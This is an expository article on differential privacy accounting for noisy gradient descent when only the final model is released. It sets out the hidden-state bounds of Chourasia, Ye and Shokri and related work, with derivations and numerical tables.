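# Reza Shokri and Jiayuan Ye on differential privacy when only the final model is released

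## How privacy loss was counted before 2021

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result of a randomised computation on the data. It matters in machine learning because trained models leak information about their training data, and an attacker who has a model's parameters can sometimes extract parts of that data. Private training algorithms limit the leak by adding random noise to every update of the model. Privacy accounting means calculating how much protection the noise provides.

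Reza Shokri and Jiayuan Ye are computer scientists at the National University of Singapore. With their colleague Rishav Chourasia, they asked how much a model reveals about any one training record when an attacker sees only the finished model, not the intermediate versions produced during training. Their main answers are in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent* (Chourasia, Ye and Shokri, 2021) and *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (Ye and Shokri, 2022). The accounting in general use at the time assumed that the attacker also sees every intermediate version.

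### The guarantee and how to measure it

Two datasets $D$ and $D'$ are neighbouring if they have the same size and differ in one record. A randomised algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every neighbouring pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, swapping one record makes any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. With $\varepsilon=5$ and the same $\delta$, it can make an outcome up to about 148 times as likely. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for failures of this bound, preferably well below one over the number of records.

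This definition is awkward for algorithms that add Gaussian noise thousands of times. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proposed comparing the two output distributions $P$ and $Q$ by their Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$:

$$R_\alpha(P\|Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

The ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ measures how strongly an output $x$ points to one dataset over the other, and a higher $\alpha$ puts more weight on the rare outputs that point most strongly. An algorithm satisfies $(\alpha,\varepsilon)$-Rényi differential privacy if this divergence is at most $\varepsilon$ for every neighbouring pair. Such an algorithm is also $\left(\varepsilon+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1},\,\delta\right)$-differentially private, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1. For a fixed $\delta$, an accountant can therefore compute the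 first parameter at many values of $\alpha$ and keep the smallest.

If one record can shift a quantity by at most $S$, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ is added to it, the divergence is at most $\alpha S^2/(2s^2)$. In training, the quantity is a gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The gradient sensitivity $S_g$ is the largest distance between the summed gradients of two neighbouring datasets at the same parameters. When training averages the gradients over $n$ records, one record moves the average by at most $S_g/n$.

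### One step of DP-SGD

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) set out DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which became the standard private training algorithm. Each step runs as follows.

1. Draw a random mini-batch, into which each of the $n$ records enters independently with probability $q$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each record in the batch.
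3. Clip: shrink any gradient longer than a threshold $C$ to length $C$, and leave shorter ones alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size $qn$.
5. Move the parameters a small distance, set by the learning rate $\eta$, against this noisy average.

The accounting depends on the third line. A neural network's gradients have no bound known in advance, but after clipping, adding or removing one record changes the sum of the gradients by at most $C$. If every record took part in the step, the step's Rényi privacy loss would be $\alpha/(2\sigma^2)$.

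(Abadi and colleagues call two datasets neighbours if one contains an extra record. Shokri and Ye replace a record instead, which can shift the sum by $2C$ and so quadruples this Gaussian cost. Epsilons from the two conventions are not directly comparable.)

### Why the bound grows with every step

Composition is the rule for combining the privacy losses of separate steps. Suppose a first release has a Rényi privacy loss of at most $\varepsilon_1$ and a second, which may depend on the first, has a loss of at most $\varepsilon_2$. The joint density of the two outputs is the density of the first times the density of the second given the first. Inside the Rényi expectation, the second factor contributes at most $e^{(\alpha-1)\varepsilon_2}$ whatever the first output was, so this bound can be taken outside the integral. The remaining integral is at most $e^{(\alpha-1)\varepsilon_1}$. Taking the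 logarithm of the product and dividing by $\alpha-1$ bounds the total loss by $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$. The bound for $K$ identical steps is therefore $K$ times the bound for one. The proof works for any loss function, so it covers neural networks.

Composition alone gives bounds too large to be useful. If $\sigma=4$ and every record takes part in each of 10,000 steps, the total Rényi privacy loss is $312.5\,\alpha$, which converts to an $\varepsilon$ of roughly 430 at $\delta=10^{-5}$.

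Using mini-batches reduces the privacy loss counted at each step, an effect called privacy amplification by subsampling. A step reveals nothing about a record outside its batch, and an attacker who cannot see the batch does not know whether the record was in it. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, reduced the problem to telling apart two one-dimensional distributions, the bell curve $N(0,\sigma^2)$ and the mixture $(1-q)\,N(0,\sigma^2)+q\,N(1,\sigma^2)$. The ratio of their densities departs from 1 by an amount proportional to $q$. These departures average to zero, so the leading term in the privacy loss comes from their square. For $q<1/5$, $\sigma\ge 4$ and $\alpha$ not too large, the privacy loss of a step is at most $2\alpha q^2/\sigma^2$.

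With $q=0.01$, the 10,000 steps above now cost $0.125\,\alpha$, or an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.5. The numerical method of Abadi and colleagues, the moments accountant, is tighter still and gives 1.26 for the same settings. The best earlier composition theorem gave 9.34. (There is a small mismatch here between proof and practice: Abadi and colleagues assumed independent sampling in the analysis, but for efficiency built their batches by shuffling the data and cutting it up.)

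Subsampling greatly reduces the Rényi privacy loss from each step, but the total still doubles when the number of steps doubles.

### What changes if only the final model is released

Composition bounds the divergence between two whole training histories. Write $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$ for the successive parameters on $D$ and $\theta'_1,\dots,\theta'_K$ for those on $D'$. Then

$$R_\alpha(\theta_K\|\theta'_K)\;\le\;R_\alpha\big((\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K)\,\|\,(\theta'_1,\dots,\theta'_K)\big)\;\le\;\text{the sum over all steps}.$$

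The first inequality holds because discarding $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_{K-1}$ is post-processing, which Mironov showed cannot increase a Rényi divergence. On their conference poster, Ye and Shokri write that the inequality holds "by definition". The hidden-state assumption is that the attacker sees $\theta_K$ and nothing earlier. The left-hand side is then the real privacy loss, and the composition bound is still valid but may be much too high.

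How much the composition bound overstates the privacy loss depends on the training run. Suppose a record affects only the first step, where it shifts the parameters by $\Delta$, and each of the $K$ steps otherwise only adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$. The composition bound is $\alpha\Delta^2/(2s^2)$, but the noise in the final parameters has total variance $Ks^2$, so their true divergence is $K$ times smaller. Now suppose the record shifts the parameters by $\Delta$ in the same direction at every step. The final shift is $K\Delta$ and the noise variance is still $Ks^2$, so the divergence is $K\alpha\Delta^2/(2s^2)$. This equals the composition bound, so hiding the intermediate models doesn't reduce the privacy loss in this case. To prove a tighter bound, one has to show that later steps reduce the effect of earlier ones.

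Abadi and colleagues considered protecting only the final parameters, treating training as a black box. They decided against it because, in general, there may be no useful, tight description of how those parameters depend on the training data, and adding enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

A loose bound makes the model less accurate, because engineers usually fix $\varepsilon$ first and then choose the noise to fit. Under the theorem of Abadi and colleagues, the required $\sigma$ grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a run four times as long needs twice the noise at each step. If the true loss grows more slowly than the bound, part of that noise is unnecessary. Ye and Shokri raise this problem for DP-SGD in particular, since it often needs many steps to reach a decent accuracy.

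### Losses that pull models together

The early hidden-state results needed assumptions about the curvature of the loss. A loss $f$ is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, so its curvature never exceeds $\beta$. It is $\lambda$-strongly convex, for some $\lambda>0$, if $f(w)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ is convex, so its curvature never falls below $\lambda$. Logistic regression with a quadratic penalty on the weights has both properties when the inputs are bounded, but neural networks in general do not.

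If two copies of a model with different parameters take the same gradient step, $w\mapsto w-\eta\nabla f(w)$, the step multiplies the difference between them by a matrix whose eigenvalues lie between $1-\eta\beta$ and $1-\eta\lambda$. When the loss is convex but not strongly convex ($\lambda=0$), a step size of at most $2/\beta$ never increases the distance between the copies. When the loss is strongly convex and the step size is at most $2/(\lambda+\beta)$, each step multiplies the distance by at most $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, $\beta=4$ and $\eta=0.1$, the distance shrinks by at least 10% per step, so at most 35% of it remains after ten steps.

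### Feldman and colleagues: amplification by iteration

Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, used the weaker property, that the copies never move farther apart. Their theorem concerns two runs that start a distance $\Delta$ apart and go through the same $T$ steps, each a non-expanding map followed by Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$. The divergence between the distributions of their end points is at most $\alpha\Delta^2/(2Ts^2)$.

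The proof converts distance into divergence gradually, using a shifted divergence defined by Feldman and colleagues. This is the divergence that remains after one distribution is allowed to move by up to a distance $z$. Applying a non-expanding map cannot increase it. Adding noise lets the permitted shift be reduced by any amount $a$, which adds $\alpha a^2/(2s^2)$ to the divergence bound. Removing the whole of $\Delta$ in one step would add $\alpha\Delta^2/(2s^2)$. Removing it in $T$ equal steps adds $T$ times $\alpha(\Delta/T)^2/(2s^2)$, which is $T$ times smaller.

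Applied to training that uses one record per step, this gives each record its own bound. Let $G$ be the largest possible gradient length and $\sigma$ the noise added to each gradient. The record used at step $t$ of $n$ has a privacy loss of at most

$$\frac{2\alpha G^2}{\sigma^2\,(n+1-t)} .$$

By the rule of thumb in *From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning* (2023), a step that would leak $\varepsilon$ if revealed leaks about $\varepsilon/k$ if the attacker sees only the model $k$ steps later. The order of the records does not have to be random or secret, which suits settings where an observer can tell whose device is taking part. However, the model must stay secret between steps, and ordinary federated learning does not meet this condition because devices share intermediate updates.

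The last record gets no benefit, since no noise is added after its own step. Feldman and colleagues proposed several remedies. One is to stop at a random step, which lowers the bound for every record to $4\alpha G^2\ln n/(n\sigma^2)$, provided the noise is fairly large. For 10,000 records, that is about 0.2% of the privacy loss from a revealed step. Another is to finish the run on public data, so that noise is added after every private record is used.

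### Balle and colleagues: strict contraction

Balle, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms*, asked more generally when random post-processing makes an output strictly more private. They drew on the theory of mixing, which studies how quickly the state of a random process stops depending on its starting point. For noisy gradient descent, they tracked how much each step shrinks distances. If every step shrinks them by a factor $c<1$, the bound after $r$ steps becomes $\alpha\Delta^2c^{\,r+1}/(2rs^2)$, where the new factor $c^{\,r+1}$ falls exponentially with $r$.

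With the curvatures and step size from the example above, the bound of Feldman and colleagues limits the privacy loss of a record with 100 steps after it to about a hundredth of the loss from a revealed step. The bound of Balle and colleagues limits it to about one and a half millionths. The number of public records needed at the end of a run also falls, from roughly proportional to the number of model parameters to proportional to the logarithm of that number.

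### The trouble with a second pass

Practical training goes over the data many times, and each pass is called an epoch. In a single pass, a given record makes the two runs differ at one step, and the identical processing that follows can only make the difference harder to detect. In the second pass, the record is used again and creates a new difference before the old one has disappeared.

Balle and colleagues' theorem assumes that two training runs start a certain distance apart and then go through the same updates, so it does not cover training over multiple epochs. Ye and Shokri write that they see no easy way to extend it except by composing the epochs, which again makes the bound on privacy loss grow in proportion to their number.

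The main bound of Feldman and colleagues covers a single epoch, and Ye and Shokri describe the analysis as limited to that case. But the general theorem allows for several gaps, and an appendix applies it to $n$ passes in a fixed order, with no composition across epochs. The resulting bound still grows linearly with the number of passes. By the same argument, each further pass adds $2\alpha G^2/(n\sigma^2)$, which is of the same order as a pass adds under subsampling. Feldman and colleagues say the two approaches are quantitatively similar, and Chourasia and colleagues repeat the point.

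The privacy loss really can grow this way for some losses, so better algebra would not have removed the growth from the bound. With a linear loss, which is convex and smooth, a record can push the parameters in the same direction on every pass, as in the second example above. If nothing confines the parameters, the true divergence then grows at exactly the rate of the appendix's bound. For a bound to stop growing, something must bring the two runs closer together between visits to the record. Strong convexity does this, and in 2021 Chourasia, Ye and Shokri used it to prove a bound that levels off as training continues.

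## 2021: a limit on privacy loss for full-batch training

Chourasia and colleagues studied noisy gradient descent in which every step uses the whole dataset. One step is

$$\theta_{k+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal C}\Big(\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L_D(\theta_k)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\sigma Z_k\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal L_D$ is the average loss over the $n$ records of $D$, $\eta$ is the step size and $Z_k$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. The convex set $\mathcal C$ contains the allowed parameters and may be the whole space. If the parameters leave $\mathcal C$, the projection $\Pi_{\mathcal C}$ moves them to the nearest point in $\mathcal C$. The attacker sees only $\theta_K$.

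Each step adds noise with variance $2\eta\sigma^2$ to the parameters, so $\sigma$ here is not the noise multiplier of DP-SGD. Altschuler and Talwar (2022) point out in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* that other papers scale the noise differently, so one has to rescale $\sigma$ before comparing results.

For a $\lambda$-strongly convex, $\beta$-smooth loss with gradient sensitivity $S_g$ and a step size below $1/\beta$, Corollary 1 of the 2021 paper bounds the Rényi privacy loss of order $\alpha$ after $K$ steps by

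$$\varepsilon=\frac{\alpha S_g^2}{\lambda\sigma^2n^2}\left(1-e^{-\lambda\eta K/2}\right).$$

However long training runs, the bracket never exceeds 1. The number of model parameters does not appear in the bound.

### From steps to a continuous process

Take two neighbouring datasets and start both runs from the same distribution. Let $U_1(\theta)$ be the average of the gradients $\nabla\mathcal L_D(\theta)$ and $\nabla\mathcal L_{D'}(\theta)$, and let $U_2(\theta)$ be half their difference. The gradient on $D$ is then $U_1+U_2$ and the gradient on $D'$ is $U_1-U_2$, so an update splits into three stages:

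1. Both runs move by $-\eta U_1$.
2. The run on $D$ moves by a further $-\eta U_2$ and the run on $D'$ by $+\eta U_2$, while the noise enters both.
3. Both runs project onto $\mathcal C$.

The shared move and the projection are post-processing because they apply the same map to both runs, so any new privacy loss comes from the middle stage.

Chourasia and colleagues spread the middle stage of each step over a time interval of length $\eta$, so $K$ steps take a total time of $\eta K$. Within each interval the parameters follow a Langevin diffusion, which means they drift gradually in some direction while random noise is added continuously. At the end of each step, the continuous process has exactly the same distribution as the real algorithm.

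The gain is that calculus now applies. During the middle stage, the density $p_t$ of the parameters on $D$ obeys the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how drift and noise move probability around:

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot(p_tV_t)+\sigma^2\Delta p_t .$$

The drift depends on where a run began the step, which cannot be determined from its current position. $V_t(\theta)$ is therefore an average of $U_2$ over the possible starting points of a run that is now at $\theta$. The density $p'_t$ on $D'$ satisfies the same kind of equation with its own field $V'_t$. Since the length of $U_2$ is at most $S_g/(2n)$, the two fields differ by at most $S_g/n$.

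### Growth and braking

Lemma 2 bounds the speed at which the privacy loss $R_\alpha$ can rise:

$$\frac{\partial R_\alpha}{\partial t}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\alpha S_g^2}{4\sigma^2n^2}\;-\;(1-\gamma)\,\sigma^2\alpha\,\frac{I_\alpha}{E_\alpha}.$$

The positive term is constant and comes from the difference in drift. The negative term slows the growth of the divergence. $E_\alpha$ is the expectation inside the Rényi divergence, $\mathbb E_{p'}[(p/p')^\alpha]$, and $I_\alpha$ is the same expectation with an extra factor $\|\nabla\log(p/p')\|^2$. Their ratio is a weighted average of the squared slope of the log-likelihood ratio. When that slope is steep, outputs more likely under $D$ lie close to outputs more likely under $D'$. Added noise mixes them, which makes the datasets harder to tell apart.

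The lemma follows from differentiating $E_\alpha$ with respect to time, substituting the Fokker–Planck equations and integrating by parts. The noise terms give the full brake. The drift terms give the product of the drift difference and the slope, and a standard inequality bounds this product by a constant plus a share $\gamma$ of the brake. The analyst can choose any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

At $\gamma=1$ the brake disappears. Integrating over a time $\eta K$ then gives $\alpha S_g^2\eta K/(4\sigma^2n^2)$, which is the bound from composition.

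### The log-Sobolev inequality

The brake depends on densities that nobody can compute for a real model. Chourasia and colleagues needed to show that it is strong whenever the accumulated privacy loss is large, and for this they used the log-Sobolev inequality. A distribution satisfies it with constant $c>0$ if, for every smooth function $f$ with a finite mean square,

$$\mathbb E[f^2\log f^2]-\mathbb E[f^2]\log\mathbb E[f^2]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla f\|^2\big].$$

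The left side measures how unevenly $f^2$ is spread, and the right side measures how steep $f$ is. Under the inequality, $f$ can vary a lot overall only if it is steep in a region with appreciable probability. A distribution with two distant clumps satisfies the inequality only with a tiny $c$, because $f$ can be flat on each clump and change only in the nearly empty gap between them.

Leonard Gross first proved the inequality for Gaussian distributions, where $1/c$ is the variance in each direction. Dominique Bakry and Michel Émery extended it to densities $e^{-g}$ with $g$ strongly convex. Vempala and Wibisono (2019), in *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm*, used it to show that Langevin diffusion approaches its limiting distribution exponentially fast in Rényi divergence. They compared one moving process with a fixed distribution, whereas the privacy problem involves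 two moving processes whose drifts keep pushing them apart.

Setting $f^2=(p/p')^\alpha$ turns the inequality into Lemma 3:

$$\frac{I_\alpha}{E_\alpha}\;\ge\;\frac{2c}{\alpha^2}\left[R_\alpha+\alpha(\alpha-1)\frac{\partial R_\alpha}{\partial\alpha}\right].$$

Both terms in the bracket are non-negative, because Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases. So the slowing effect gets stronger as privacy loss builds up.

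The derivative in $\alpha$ looks like a nuisance, but dropping it would make the final limit $\alpha$ times larger. Chourasia and colleagues kept it and worked with $r=R_\alpha/\alpha$. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$, and along curves on which $\alpha-1$ grows at the rate $\sigma^2c$, the two lemmas reduce to

$$\frac{dr}{dt}\;\le\;\frac{S_g^2}{2\sigma^2n^2}-\sigma^2c\,r .$$

Growth is constant and braking is proportional to $r$, so $r$ can rise only to the level at which they cancel. The loss is zero at every order when training begins, which gives Theorem 2:

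$$\varepsilon=\frac{\alpha S_g^2}{2c\,\sigma^4n^2}\left(1-e^{-\sigma^2c\,\eta K}\right).$$

The theorem holds for any loss with gradient sensitivity $S_g$, convex or not, provided that the parameters satisfy the log-Sobolev inequality with the same $c$ throughout training.

### Where strong convexity comes in

Lemma 5 gives that $c$ by bounding $1/c$, which behaves like a variance. A map that multiplies distances by at most $L$ multiplies $1/c$ by at most $L^2$, and adding Gaussian noise of variance $v$ increases $1/c$ by at most $v$.

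With a strongly convex, smooth loss and $\eta<1/\beta$, the gradient part of a step shrinks distances by a factor of at most $1-\eta\lambda$, and then the noise adds $2\eta\sigma^2$. Suppose that $1/c$ equals $2\sigma^2/\lambda$ before the step. Afterwards it is at most

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2\,\frac{2\sigma^2}{\lambda}+2\eta\sigma^2=\frac{2\sigma^2}{\lambda}\left(1-\eta\lambda+\eta^2\lambda^2\right),$$

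which is smaller than before, because $\eta\lambda<1$. Projection never increases distances and does no harm. If the initial parameters are Gaussian with variance $2\sigma^2/\lambda$, the constant $c=\lambda/(2\sigma^2)$ therefore holds at every moment of training. Putting it into Theorem 2 gives Corollary 1.

Earlier researchers had bounded the privacy loss with a different argument. If noisy gradient descent runs long enough with tiny steps, its output comes close to a sample from the density proportional to $e^{-\mathcal L_D/\sigma^2}$, and such a sample is differentially private under suitable conditions. That argument covers only the end of a long run, whereas Corollary 1 holds at every step. In the best earlier version, the required computation also grew with the number of parameters.

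### An example with an exact answer

For most losses, the distribution of $\theta_K$ has no known closed form. The squared-distance loss $\ell(\theta;x)=\tfrac12\|\theta-x\|^2$ is an exception. Minimising it over the dataset gives the mean of the data, and its curvature is 1 everywhere, so $\lambda=\beta=1$.

Let every record have length at most $S_g/2$. In $D$, the first record is $x_1$ and all the others are zero. $D'$ is the same except that its first record is $x_1'=-x_1$, with the two a distance $S_g$ apart. Both runs start at zero, without projection. On $D$ the update is

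$$\theta_{k+1}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_k+\eta\,\frac{x_1}{n}+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\sigma Z_k .$$

This only rescales the parameters, shifts them and adds Gaussian noise, so every model is Gaussian. Write $q=(1-\eta)^K$. After $K$ steps the means of the two runs are $\frac{S_g}{n}(1-q)$ apart, and both runs have variance $\frac{2\sigma^2}{2-\eta}(1-q^2)$ in each coordinate. With this gap and this variance, the Gaussian divergence formula gives

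$$R_\alpha=\frac{\alpha S_g^2}{4\sigma^2n^2}\,(2-\eta)\,\frac{1-q}{1+q}.$$

The values in the table are calculated from the three formulas, using the settings of the paper's main figure: $\alpha=10$, $S_g=4$, $n=5000$, $\eta=0.02$, $\sigma=0.02$ and $\lambda=1$.

| Steps | Composition | Corollary 1 | Exact loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0015 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 0.0080 | 0.0101 | 0.0061 |
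| 1,000 | 0.0800 | 0.0160 | 0.0079 |
| 10,000 | 0.8000 | 0.0160 | 0.0079 |

The bound from composition is only 0.3% too high after ten steps, but it is ten times too high after 1,000 steps and a hundred times too high after 10,000. Corollary 1 gives a higher bound than composition until about step 160. Both bounds are valid, so one can always use the lower of the two.

The true loss levels off because each run settles around the mean of its own dataset. Those means are only 0.0008 apart, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.02. For ordinary differential privacy with $\delta=10^{-5}$, composition gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.0 after 10,000 steps, and Corollary 1 gives 0.27.

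### What "tight" means

From this example Chourasia and colleagues derived a lower bound, Theorem 3. For some loss and some pair of neighbouring datasets, the privacy loss is at least

$$\frac{\alpha S_g^2}{4\sigma^2n^2}\left(1-e^{-\eta K}\right).$$

No valid general bound can go below this. In their conference talk they describe the upper bound as tight "up to a small constant of 4". (The main text of the paper prints the exponent of the upper bound for this loss as $-\eta K$, but Corollary 1 gives $-\eta K/2$. The factor of 4 holds either way.)

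The factor of four overstates how loose Corollary 1 is, because Theorem 3 simplifies the exact loss and ends up at about half of it. Corollary 1's limit is never much more than twice the exact loss in the table. Early in training, the excess comes from the choice $\gamma=\tfrac12$, which doubles the growth term. Later it comes mainly from the log-Sobolev constant $c$. For the squared-distance loss, Chourasia and colleagues could prove the log-Sobolev inequality with a constant nearly twice as large, which lowers the limit from 0.0160 to 0.0081, just above the exact loss of 0.0079.

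One example cannot show that the squared-distance loss is the worst case. Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024), in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy*, settled this by finding the exact worst-case loss for all strongly convex, smooth losses, for step sizes up to $2/(\lambda+\beta)$. After conversion to the noise scale used here, their formula at $\lambda=1$ is identical to the exact expression above. Their proof does without the log-Sobolev inequality. It constructs a third process that starts on one run and finishes on the other, driven by the same noise, and uses the contraction of gradient steps to limit the cost of the switch. By their account it improves on earlier Rényi bounds by a factor of 2. (Ye and Shokri had already tightened the full-batch bound somewhat in 2022.)

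Tightness in this sense concerns the worst case over loss functions and datasets, so a particular training run may leak far less. If the two records in the example were a tenth as far apart, the exact privacy loss would be a hundred times smaller, but the bound in Corollary 1, computed with the same $S_g$, would not change.

### What it buys in accuracy

Chourasia and colleagues measured accuracy by the excess training loss, meaning how far the average loss of the released model lies above the minimum. Let $L$ be the largest gradient length of any record and $d$ the number of parameters. For step sizes up to $\lambda/(2\beta^2)$, the expected excess after $K$ steps is at most

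$$\frac{2\beta}{\lambda}\left(\frac{L^2}{\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda\eta K}+d\sigma^2\right).$$

The first term in the bracket is the error from stopping early, and the second is the error from noise. Reducing the first term takes more steps, and under composition more steps require more noise, which raises the second term. By Corollary 1, a noise variance of $\sigma^2=4\alpha L^2/(\lambda\varepsilon'n^2)$ keeps the Rényi loss below a target $\varepsilon'$ for any number of steps. Training can then continue until the first term is negligible, which takes $\frac{2\beta^2}{\lambda^2}\log\frac{n^2\varepsilon'}{\alpha d}$ steps at the largest permitted step size.

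The paper compares the result with earlier methods for losses with $L=1$. The table leaves out constants and factors of $\log(1/\delta)$.

| Method | Excess training loss | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy SGD, counted by composition | $d\log^2 n/(\lambda n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $n^2$ |
| DP-SVRG, a variance-reduced method | $d\log n/(\lambda n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $(n+\beta/\lambda)\log(\lambda n^2\varepsilon^2/d)$ |
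| Noise added to the finished model | $\beta d/(\lambda^2n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $(\beta/\lambda)\,n\log(n^2\varepsilon^2/d)$ |
| Random term added to the loss | $d/(\lambda n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | not given |
| Noisy gradient descent, Corollary 1 | $\beta d/(\lambda^2n^2\varepsilon^2)$ | $(\beta^2/\lambda^2)\,n\log(n^2\varepsilon^2/d)$ |

In 2014, Raef Bassily, Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta proved that no private algorithm can guarantee an error of smaller order than $d/(\varepsilon^2n^2)$ in this setting, unless that quantity exceeds 1. Noisy gradient descent reaches this order, apart from a factor of $\log(1/\delta)$, if $\beta/\lambda^2$ is treated as a constant. But when $\beta/\lambda$ is large, the old guarantee for noisy SGD can be better. The new analysis showed that noisy gradient descent matches the best known methods, but not that it improves on them, since adding noise once, to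 the finished model, already achieved the same error with fewer gradient computations.

The saving over composition in this setting is also modest, because strongly convex problems converge quickly. At the recommended stopping point, the composition bound is larger than the bound in Corollary 1 by a factor of about $\frac14\log\frac{n^2\varepsilon'}{\alpha d}$. This factor is about 4 in the example, which has a million records, 100 parameters and $\varepsilon'/\alpha=0.0016$.

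### Two restrictions

Altschuler and Talwar called the 2021 result "breakthrough work" and noted that it was restricted to full batches and strongly convex losses. Chourasia and colleagues had listed non-convex losses, non-smooth losses and stochastic gradient updates as open problems, and noted that deep learning uses all of them.

Lemma 5 fails when the loss is not convex. The log-Sobolev inequality can still hold, since Vempala and Wibisono describe many distributions that satisfy it without being log-concave. But without convexity, a gradient step can stretch distances by a factor of up to $1+\eta\beta$. With $\beta=4$ and $\eta=0.02$, the upper bound on $1/c$ then rises by about 17% per step, even before the noise is added, and the guaranteed slowdown in the growth of privacy loss soon becomes negligible.

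The 2021 proof covers only full-batch training, in which every update requires the gradient of every record. Because this takes so much computation, practitioners train on mini-batches. A record is then absent from most steps, but the 2021 analysis does not lower its bound on privacy loss to account for this. Ye and Shokri addressed mini-batch training in 2022.

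## 2022: mini-batch training, and when the new bound beats the old one

In mini-batch training, each update uses only $b$ of the $n$ records, so an epoch has $m=n/b$ updates. Ye and Shokri analysed an algorithm that shuffles the data once, splits it into $m$ batches and goes through them in the same order in every epoch. Each update moves the parameters by $\eta$ times the batch's average gradient and adds Gaussian noise of variance $2\eta\sigma^2$, as in the full-batch case. The attacker sees only the parameters after $K$ epochs and does not know which batch held which record.

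### Why the 2021 bound fails on small batches

An update on a batch looks like a full-batch update on a dataset of $b$ records. One can therefore put $b$ in place of $n$ in Corollary 1 and count only the one update per epoch that uses the differing record. This gives Theorem 2.1 of the 2022 paper:

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\alpha S_g^2}{\lambda\sigma^2b^2}\left(1-e^{-\lambda\eta K/2}\right).$$

Theorem 2.1's bound is valid, but its limit is $(n/b)^2$ times the full-batch limit. The paper's running example has $n=50$, $b=2$, $\eta=0.02$, $\sigma^2=4$, $S_g=4$, $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=4$, and the figures below use $\alpha=10$. With full batches and the same noise, Corollary 1 levels off at 0.016, while Theorem 2.1 levels off at 10. Composition adds about 0.002 per epoch, so training would have to run for 5,000 epochs before Theorem 2.1 gave a smaller bound than composition.

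Theorem 2.1 does not account for two sources of protection. First, in the example, 24 of the 25 updates in an epoch do not use the differing record but still add noise. Second, the attacker does not know which update in the epoch used the record.

### Updates that skip the record

Lemma 3.2 covers the first of these, for batches in a fixed order. Write $R_\alpha$ for the privacy loss before an update and $R^+_\alpha$ for the loss after it. If the batch does not contain the differing record,

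$$\frac{R^+_\alpha}{\alpha}\;\le\;\frac{R_{\alpha'}}{\alpha'}\left(1+\frac{2c\,\eta\sigma^2}{L^2}\right)^{-1},$$

and if it does,

$$\frac{R^+_\alpha}{\alpha}\;\le\;\frac{R_\alpha}{\alpha}+\frac{\eta S_g^2}{4\sigma^2b^2}.$$

Here $c$ is the log-Sobolev constant before the update, and $L$ is the largest factor by which the gradient step can multiply distances. For step sizes below $2/(\lambda+\beta)$, $L$ equals $1-\eta\lambda$. The order $\alpha'$ lies between 1 and $\alpha$. The change of order is harmless because the resulting bounds on the loss are proportional to $\alpha$.

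The increase in the second case comes from ordinary composition. In the first case, both runs apply the same map and then add noise, so the step adds no new difference between them. The growth inequality from 2021 then has only its negative term, which reduces the privacy loss by a multiplicative factor.

How strong that factor is depends on how long training has been running. Let $\rho=(1-\eta\lambda)^2$, which is 0.9604 in the example. For a run that starts from a fixed point, the factor after $t$ updates is

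$$\rho\cdot\frac{1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{t-1}}{1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{t}}.$$

The factor is 0.49 at $t=1$, so a single update roughly halves the privacy loss. Later it rises towards 0.96. Early in training the parameters have a narrow distribution, and a fixed amount of noise blurs it a great deal. Later the distribution is already wide, so the same noise makes little difference. If the loss function is convex but not strongly convex, $\rho=1$ and the factor is $t/(t+1)$. The product of these factors over successive updates is $1/2$, then $1/3$, then $1/4$, which is the amplification by iteration that Feldman and colleagues had proved by a different method.

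The lemma also improves the 2021 bound for full batches. Ye and Shokri split the noise of each update in two, so that every update ends with a stage that only adds noise. This lowers the limit by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda/2$ and removes the requirement that the initial parameters be Gaussian.

### Splitting each epoch in half

Applying the lemma directly gives a bound that levels off but is still too high. Late in training, the update that uses the record adds 0.05 to the privacy loss, and the 24 updates that skip it multiply the loss by $\rho^{24}\approx0.38$. For a record in the first batch, the loss at the end of an epoch settles at about 0.031.

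To do better, Ye and Shokri use a "seemingly artificial" split of each epoch into two halves, where the epoch starts at the update that uses the record. For the first half, they argue as if the attacker had seen the model at the start of the epoch. Composition then leaves the old loss unchanged, but the new difference starts from a known point, where noise is most effective, and the loss it causes falls from 0.05 to 0.0033 by the twelfth update. In the remaining 13 updates, the lemma shrinks the old and new losses together by a factor of at least $1/\rho^{13}\approx1.7$. The loss carried over from earlier epochs therefore stays below 0.0081.

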